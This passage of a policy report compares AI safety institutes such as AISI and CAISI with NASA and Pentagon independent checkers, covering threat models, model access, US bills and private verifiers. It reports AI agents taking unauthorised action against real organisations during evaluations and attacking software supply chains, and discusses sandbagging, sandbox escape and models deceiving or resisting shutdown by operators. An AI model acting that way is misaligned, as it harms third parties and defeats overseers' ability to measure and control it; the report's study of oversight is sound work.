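- The two highest grades required a model to build tools that could carry out tasks, which few did. AISI has since found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months.

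The grading was a smaller weakness. On the first scale, the AI grader agreed with human experts less than the experts agreed with each other (0.72 versus 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The threat model is still AISI's own, because its six stages came from law and crime reports, not from a developer. Developers influenced the study through the model descriptions that the researchers read at the start. If no document mentioned a feature that would help criminals, the researchers would probably not have looked for it.

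### What CAISI does

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to Carvao (2026), *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, an opinion article first published by Forbes, the Trump administration renamed it while dismantling the previous administration's AI safety policies, then returned to testing models before their release.

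The institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

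Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. This deals with the problem in the fraud study, because testers can see more of what a model can do when it no longer refuses. An attacker would also have this kind of model after stealing it or finding a reliable way around its refusals.

The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Officials from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. CAISI could therefore base its own threat models on intelligence that no developer has. NIST does not say whether it does, who decides which harms to test for, or whether CAISI sees the developer's threat model before that decision. The public evidence is enough to place CAISI at level three, because it runs its own tests on the developers' models,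 though its private work may go further.

The known results don't show how far CAISI builds its own threat models. Carvao notes that CAISI has said its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered weaknesses that the companies later fixed. That shows the tests were useful, but an outside tester can find a weakness using the developer's own list of threats. Carvao also mentions that the reviews involve shared datasets and workflows, which could make CAISI's tests resemble the companies' own.

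CAISI's role may also make it harder for it to check companies' work strictly. The Commerce Department has made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, research and best practice on commercial AI, and one purpose of the agreements is to encourage "voluntary product improvements". This gives CAISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, much as NASA's checkers need to keep working with the projects they examine. NIST's announcement gives no budget or staff numbers for CAISI, so it is hard to judge how thorough those evaluations could have been.

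### Who decides what the institutes can see

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026, based on other news reports, that AISI would not get access to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI still had some contact with OpenAI's models, since it published a study of GPT-6 Astra three days later. In that study's simulation, the model attacked other people's software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

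AISI can still write threat models about systems it can't see, and test any model that the public can use. But it loses the chance to find dangers before release, and probably access to versions without safeguards.

Access also differs from one institute to the next. A 2026 study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, found no common framework for granting or withdrawing outside evaluators' access to models, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. The researchers worried most that a hacker could use an evaluator's login to reach an unreleased model.

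On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

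The order contains the beginnings of a narrow government threat model. It calls for classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the results determine whether the system covers a model. The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon might therefore fall outside the system, although CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements.

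The same month, the government used a much stronger power, export controls. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Export controls let the government restrict who may receive a model, but they don't entitle an institute to test it.

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final but did not release the document or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and in September received 132 pages, which revealed only a small part of the framework (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration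 later refused to hand over key documents despite reaching an agreement with the group that month (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the test questions were public, developers could train their models on them, and detailed attack scenarios could help attackers. AISI also withholds details for security reasons, but it publishes the harms it tests for and a good deal about its methods. Outsiders can therefore ask what it has left out, which they can't do for most of the American system.

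### What developers promise about outside checks

An institute that wanted to compare threat models would start with the developers' safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping to develop biological weapons, and describes the safeguards the company will add if a model acquires it.

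*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices already found across the twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

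The headline scores don't isolate outside validation of threat models, but several others bear on it:

| What the researchers assessed | Result across the twelve frameworks |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including how they could lead to harm | Median of 16 per cent |
| Looking for previously unknown risks | Most companies near zero |
| Having a dedicated executive risk officer | Median of zero |
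| Involving internal auditors | Seven companies at zero |

The second row matters most for parallel threat modeling. Most companies list their categories of danger in advance and don't commit to a process for finding others. A second threat model is useful because it could find dangers missing from those lists, but the developers give no sign of expecting one. Companies that don't promise to let even their own auditors check their decisions seem unlikely to have promised to let a government institute challenge their threat models.

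Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written commitments rather than their practices. A company may consult outside experts on its threat models without committing to it, and several have let AISI or CAISI test their AI models. The researchers work at SaferAI, which proposed the risk management approach they used as their standard, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment. Still, a company can easily drop an unwritten promise when a release is running late.

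The law now gives these documents more weight. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. In the European Union, a developer can show that it meets its legal duties by signing a Code of Practice. The Code requires it to send a framework to the EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The office's work on these documents is at level one, because it starts with the developer's account. The Code sets criteria for risk management, so the office can ask whether a developer has analysed its risks properly, but it could still miss a danger that neither the developer nor the Code's drafters had thought of.

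### How much the threat models overlap

The institutes and the developers name many of the same dangers. The frameworks that METR compared cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that copy themselves, and AISI tests for all of these. AISI's list also includes fraud, manipulation and the effects of relying on AI across society. But teams that name the same danger may expect it to arise in different ways. For example, two teams can both list cyberattacks while one considers only stolen passwords and the other only sabotaged software updates.

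There are several reasons to expect the pathways to overlap as well:

- AISI hires from leading AI companies, so some of its staff learned to think about these risks at the firms they now test.
- It has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models.
- Some leading developers use Inspect, the testing software that AISI released for free, and OpenAI and Anthropic have cited AgentHarm, its test of whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks.
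- It has run studies with contractors, such as the security company Irregular. A contractor that also worked for developers could bring the same assumptions to both.

None of this proves that the two sides miss the same dangers, and some of the contact is useful. AISI could not test a company's monitoring system, for example, without learning how it works. But separate teams tend to make the same mistakes on hard problems even without contact, and contact makes an institute's agreement with a developer weaker evidence still.

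The institutes also borrow methods from one another. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026. AISI (2026) reported that their ten-member network, which includes the EU, completed its first guide to good evaluation practice that same month. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but also make it more likely that all ten members will miss the same thing.

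The best reason to expect a government's threat model to differ from a developer's is that the government can draw on different information. Police know how fraudsters work, and intelligence agencies have information about hostile groups that they won't share with companies. AISI's fraud study used some of this knowledge. Developers have other information, such as records of how people try to misuse their products, and AISI wants to analyse that data with them.

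AISI underestimated the danger of its own testing. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attacked a software supply chain without permission. In March AISI had published a test of whether agents could break out of the sealed environments that evaluators run them in, but studying that danger did not ensure that the institute protected itself against a similar one.

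Measuring how far two threat models overlap requires having both, written precisely enough to compare. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that assessments of AI misuse often don't state their assumptions about the attacker. He proposes that evaluators record six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

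The three criminals in AISI's fraud study differ mainly in technical skill and organisation. The published description doesn't specify how much money they have or how long they would spend on a victim, although a romance scam can take months. A developer who assumed a patient, well-funded gang could reach a different conclusion about the same model without realising that the two studies had tested different threats.

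## Whether the two precedents carry over to AI

A government AI institute could write its own threat models today, without any new law. The case for asking it to do so, with the NASA program and the Pentagon test office as precedents, rests on four premises:

1. Developers' own threat models are incomplete or biased.
2. An office that does its own analysis finds some of what they leave out.
3. Five features made this possible at the two offices: legal access, a fixed moment of review, skilled staff, protected money and a right to report.
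4. An AI institute can have those features, and its task is similar enough for them to work.

There is good evidence that developers leave dangers out, but it is less clear that a separate threat model would catch them, because the Pentagon test office found most of its best-documented faults by testing.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), a memo for the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes that the Pentagon test the AI models it buys as it tests weapons, first under controlled conditions and then under realistic ones. It recommends what to test for, when to test and how to judge the results, but not how independent the testers should be. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) does discuss independence, but takes its precedents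 from other fields, such as financial auditing, drug regulation and forensic science.

### What developers leave out

NASA's failure analyses did not cover software, and the Army's plans for its howitzer did not account for roadside bombs. AI companies' published safety frameworks also scored poorly on identifying risks, though a company may do more than its framework promises.

AI companies also control most of the checking. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the tests, who pays and what becomes public. AISI and CAISI run tests too, but they need the companies' consent. The Federation of American Scientists overlooks those tests when it argues, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), that safety claims still rely "entirely" on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors they select.

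None of this shows that companies leave dangers out on purpose, but the remedy depends on why they are left out. If a company has a motive to omit dangers, the second account has to come from someone it doesn't pay. If its staff just overlook some, a second team inside the company would help too.

A government institute also overlooks things. AISI, for example, did not foresee that its cyber evaluation would lead AI agents to act against real organisations. So this premise supports having two threat models, but it gives no reason to trust the government's over the developer's where they disagree.

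### Whether a separate analysis finds it

GAO judged the Pentagon test office's concerns valid in all ten of the disputes it examined in 2015. But the office usually made its case by demanding a more realistic test or by reanalysing the data. For example, a realistic test exposed the Javelin's launch fault, which no one had predicted. An AI institute could do the same by testing models the way people use them, even without a written threat model.

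The howitzer case comes closest to a separate threat model, because the office drew on its own knowledge of recent combat. But the Army had already considered roadside bombs and decided to discount them. The office made a useful correction to a bad assumption, but it did not find a danger the developer had missed.

Little public evidence shows what NASA's system reference models caught, and Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that separate teams will miss some of the same problems. A second threat model should still help, but neither office's record shows how much.

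So the precedents give moderate support to an institute that runs its own tests on its own terms, and weak support to one that writes its own threat model. But the two activities overlap, because the office needed some idea of how soldiers would treat the missile to ask for the Javelin test, and that idea is a small piece of a threat model.

### Which features mattered

The five features occurred together at both offices, so it is hard to tell what each contributed. Two cases from the Pentagon's test office allow a rough comparison of the effect of a fixed point of review. The office could hold out for better tests of the Navy's P-8A aircraft because full-rate production required its report. It could not hold up low-rate production of the Marine Corps' radar, which required no report, even though its arguments were good.

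Access and staff matter too. The Pentagon's test office lost its test data repository for two months in 2025, and when it was short of people in the 1980s, it copied from the military services' own documents. An AI institute with a legal right to every record but too few people to read them would probably copy from the AI developers' documents.

Protected money is the weakest item on the list because neither office's budget had much protection from the office's own leadership, though project managers could not touch it. The Pentagon test office worked that way for four decades, so its findings did not depend on such protection. But the lack of it let the Secretary of Defense cut the office quickly in 2025.

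Several of the weapons test office's successes depended on a senior official who took its side. The head of Pentagon purchasing told the Army to develop the howitzer's armour, and the Secretary of Defense found the money for better F-35 test ranges. A checker that can only report needs someone above the developer with the authority and the will to act on its reports. For weapons, that person is in the same department, but no official has had a settled role of this kind for AI models.

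AI institutes already share some features with the two precedents. AISI has skilled staff and publishes many of its results. But both AISI and CAISI need companies' consent to access unreleased models, and no law requires companies to submit them at a set point.

Their independence from their own governments is also uncertain. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that staff at a Commerce Department centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which seems to be a new name for CAISI. The Pentagon test office faces pressure from the Secretary, but its director at least has a legal right to send Congress the same report the Secretary receives.

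A law could supply most of these features. Whether they would work depends on how closely checking an AI model resembles checking a weapon or a spacecraft, and there are four serious objections to that comparison.

### The government doesn't buy most AI

NASA and the Pentagon pay for the systems that their checkers examine, so they can require access in the contract. AI companies sell mostly to the public, and a government institute has no such contract to enforce.

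But a government can require access without being the customer. Drug companies in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration that a product is safe before selling it. Since 1992 they have also paid fees that fund its review of their clinical trials. Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay for their own checks in a similar way.

A contract also guarantees less than the objection implies. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state's auditor asked the unemployment agency for data about an algorithmic system. The agency relied on the outside company that had developed the system to answer such requests. Although the government was the company's customer, the agency failed to supply credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits.

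Being the customer also gives a government a reason to overlook a product's faults. The Pentagon wanted the tank and the transport aircraft that its test office had criticised, and bought them. An AI institute that isn't waiting for a product has less reason to overlook faults, but it may have others. A government can want an industry to succeed without buying much from it, and CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact.

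So the objection holds for today's voluntary arrangements, though a law could resolve it. But drug regulators mostly review evidence that the company produced. Their example shows how an institute could get access, but it is little help in deciding whether the institute should then write its own threat model.

### A general-purpose model has no specification

The Javelin has one purpose, and the Army specified how well it should perform. Intelligence staff write a separate threat report for each major weapon. Nobody writes a complete list of what a general-purpose AI model should do or who might misuse it.

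This is a serious problem for verification but less so for validation, which can show that a requirement is itself wrong, as with the Mars lander's leg sensors. Because there is no official threat assessment, an institute has reason to write one. It could follow the example of AISI's fraud study, which started from the stages of a crime.

An institute can't list every threat. A ship's testers need to consider perhaps a few dozen kinds of missile, while a model that can write code and answer questions has uses that nobody has thought of yet. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a stated boundary that names the version of the system, its permitted uses, its users, its safeguards and whatever the evaluators left out. This keeps readers from taking a narrow result for a general one, but it leaves most uses of a model unexamined.

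Congress could shorten the list by naming the outcomes that matter most. The *FRONTIER Act*, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House in July 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Most of the romance scams in AISI's study would fall outside this definition, because each is a separate incident with one victim.

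That definition gives threat modellers a place to start, because they can work backward from 50 deaths. But under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two reviewers could agree on every pathway to harm and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk. The Pentagon's testers rarely face this problem, since they report whether a weapon works and others decide whether it is worth buying.

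### Models change faster than tests

It took from 1993 until about 1997 for the Army's Javelin to go from its first operational test to a test that revealed the launch fault. An AI company might release several models in that time. AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months. If the doubling takes four months, then between one review and the next the tasks would grow as follows:

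| Time between reviews | Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times |
| 18 months | 23 times |

An annual test of a frequently updated AI model would be out of date for most of the year. A threat model lasts longer, because a fraudster has to find a victim and win the victim's trust whichever AI model he uses. An institute can write the threat model before an AI model exists, prepare the tests, and run them on each release in days. This is the best argument for having an institute write its own threat models in advance instead of waiting for the developer's.

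The institute would still have to revise a threat model when AI removes an obstacle that the threat model relied on. If the threat model assumes that only a skilled group can carry out a certain attack, an AI system that supplies the skill makes that assumption false. The Pentagon's critical intelligence parameters serve this purpose for weapons. They are thresholds in an enemy's capability that force a review when crossed. The institute could attach similar thresholds to the assumptions in its threat models.

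Pistillo and Stix recommend that the Pentagon test models in stages. It would start with low-stakes settings, where a model has few permissions and sees only unclassified information, and gradually move to riskier ones. If a model did something worrying in a realistic setting, the testers would send it back to controlled tests.

Staffing is the harder limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposal for checking models, points out that a required check "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An institute with too few people to examine every release would have to delay some models or let them through after a cursory look. The Pentagon test office reached that position in 2025, even though weapons change much more slowly than AI models.

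### A model may behave differently when tested

Unlike a missile, an AI model may be able to recognise that it is being tested. Pistillo and Stix warn that it might then underperform on purpose, for example by giving wrong answers to questions it can answer, which AI researchers call sandbagging. A low score on a dangerous task could mean that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

Tests can still reveal problems. Pistillo and Stix wrote in 2025 that some evaluations could detect when a model did not behave as intended, but that they knew of none that could guarantee it would. They compare testing to a "background check", which looks for bad signs but cannot prove good character. The Pentagon's adversarial cyber tests have the same limit.

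Testers can also use control evaluations, in which they assume that the model is working against the people who run it and check whether the monitoring, permissions and shutdown procedures would stop it. A threat model makes this much easier, because someone has to work out what a hostile model would try.

By performing badly in a test, a model can distort the evidence about which pathways are open, but not the institute's list of pathways, because writing a threat model doesn't depend on how any particular model behaves. Extra testers are little help if the model fools all of them for the same reason, and even complete separation between the institute and the developer would not remove that shared weakness.

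The two offices' experience is of limited use for AI threat modeling. They dealt with program staff who had an interest in a good result, and with faults that did not change while people looked for them. Neither had to test a system that might itself try to influence the result.

### Private verifiers

Governments could also license private organisations to do the checking. Kalkar and colleagues describe an independent verification organisation as an expert body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and risk. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets a state agency designate such bodies but does not require any company to use one. Connecticut approved a pilot with up to five of these bodies.

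Much depends on who chooses and pays the verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI companies could shop for verifiers in the same way. They propose that the companies pay into a pooled fund whose administrator picks and pays the verifier. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto.

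This design would meet NASA's definition of financial independence. It might also protect the checkers from the cuts that hit the Pentagon test office, since their money would come from fees rather than a department's budget. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to shield the body that licenses verifiers from political shifts and limits on government funding. A legislature would still have to make the fees compulsory, and could later repeal them.

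The proposal does less for threat modeling. In the paper's design, a verifier checks whether a system meets specified requirements but should not decide by itself which risks call for government action, so another body would have to write down the dangers first. But the verifier would record its question, methods and evidence in a plan before testing begins, much as the Pentagon test office approves a plan before an operational test.

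Shared blind spots are a problem here too. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies and their contractors. They cite other researchers who worry about a "monoculture" of people who think about AI risks in similar ways. Licensing would confirm that verifiers are competent, but it would not make them less similar to the developers.

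The July version of the FRONTIER Act could help a little with this, because each verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence. Verifiers would also have a reason to look hard for problems, since a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the company failed to make. This might encourage verifiers to report every minor doubt, but that is probably better than having them report too little.

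Third Way's *Check Before Launch* presents CAISI and private verifiers as two of the strongest ways to vet models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology leans towards the government, arguing that with roughly five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The argument about speed is convincing because there are so few developers. A government-run assessment would be more independent of the companies, but not of the government.

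### Hired reviewers, annual audits and the Pentagon as a customer

The quickest alternative is for developers to hire their own reviewers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

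These reviewers may see more than AISI or CAISI can, and they could start work within weeks. But when NASA let developers hire their own reviewers, it had to appoint a second team to watch them. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing findings already threaten the independence of evaluators inside AI companies. If governments rely on this arrangement, they should at least copy NASA and require the reviewers to send their reports to a public body.

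From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo an annual audit of how they assess catastrophic risks, conducted by competent, financially independent auditors. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law doesn't name an authority to designate the auditors. An annual audit can establish whether a company follows good procedures and keeps its promises, but it is too infrequent to be the main check on individual models, because several could be released between audits.

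The Pentagon can also check the AI it buys, under purchase contracts that AI institutes lack. In June and July 2025 it hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes under agreements with negotiable terms. Pistillo and Stix suggest writing the expected test results into those agreements, so that a company gets the production contract only if its model meets them.

This is the closest match to the weapons precedent, but it covers only a small part of the problem. Pistillo and Stix worry mainly about harm to the government as a user, such as a model that leaks secret data, resists being shut down or deceives its operators. An agency testing a model for its own use has little reason to examine how the same model might help a fraudster. The Pentagon test office is also poorly placed to take on more work, since it closed its directorate for policy and emerging technologies after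 the 2025 cuts.

### The bills before Congress

Three proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models were before Congress at the start of December 2026. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on several of the features that mattered at the two offices:

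| Feature | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and staff | Private verifiers test the models | Private verifiers test the models | Government evaluators work inside the companies |
| Moment of review | Every six months, in the July version | Before release, which needs approval | Before a company uses a model internally or releases it |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Set through the approval process | Set by the government |

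The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three on access. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest, partly because it would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Its review before internal use matters because a model could cause harm inside a company long before the public sees it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy as saying the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work". The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

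The July text of the FRONTIER Act shows how easily a law can build in the developer's view of the danger. It defines an assessment as a review of whether a company's own framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The framework describes how the company sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A verifier could run its own tests under this definition, but it would start from the developer's framework. That is level one of the four levels of checking, possibly with some level three.

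That text would also require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with their own frameworks. A company could pass every audit with a framework that left out an important danger, just as the Mars lander's code satisfied a bad requirement.

As far as their published descriptions show, none of the three strongly protects political independence. Hashim and colleagues mention no protected budget for the regulator and no right for its staff to report directly to Congress. Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary in charge, who would therefore have weaker protection than the director of the Pentagon test office. Even the director's protection did not prevent cuts to the office's staff.

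Other measures could fill part of the gap. In June 2026 a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, it would make CAISI harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to fund the center each year. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

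A short addition would bring any of these bills closer to parallel threat modeling. It could require the regulator to write and date its own threat model before reading the developer's, then send the developer a list of the differences. This would cost little compared with the testing, and it would produce the comparison that nobody has yet published.

### Five choices for the design of an institute

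The two offices offer lessons on each of these choices, but the evidence behind them varies a great deal.

| Choice | Lesson from the NASA program | Lesson from the Pentagon test office | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threat model | Analysts can rank the dangers themselves, but need the developer's documents and code to trace most of them | Someone other than the developer should describe the threat, or the developer may fit it to the product | Moderate. The howitzer is a clear case, but only one |
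| Whether the institute writes it before seeing the developer's | Outside contractors at Marshall wrote their analysis first and compared it afterwards, so the order is practical | No direct lesson, because the developer has no separate threat model to compare | Weak. It rests mainly on reasoning about copied mistakes, and separate teams still share blind spots |
| Who can cut the budget | Congress can reject a cut that the administration has to request | A law that creates an office does not stop the Secretary from removing its staff | Strong. Both things happened after May 2025 |
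| Who must publish | A fault recorded nowhere, like the one on TDRS-K, is hard for other teams to learn from | A duty to report to Congress can continue after the public loses access | Moderate. Officials credit the office's right to report, but nobody has isolated its effect |
| Who decides | A manager who accepts a risk should have to record the reasons | A report that must come before a decision gives the checker leverage, but the Pentagon can still buy the weapon | Moderate. The case histories agree, but have no comparison group |
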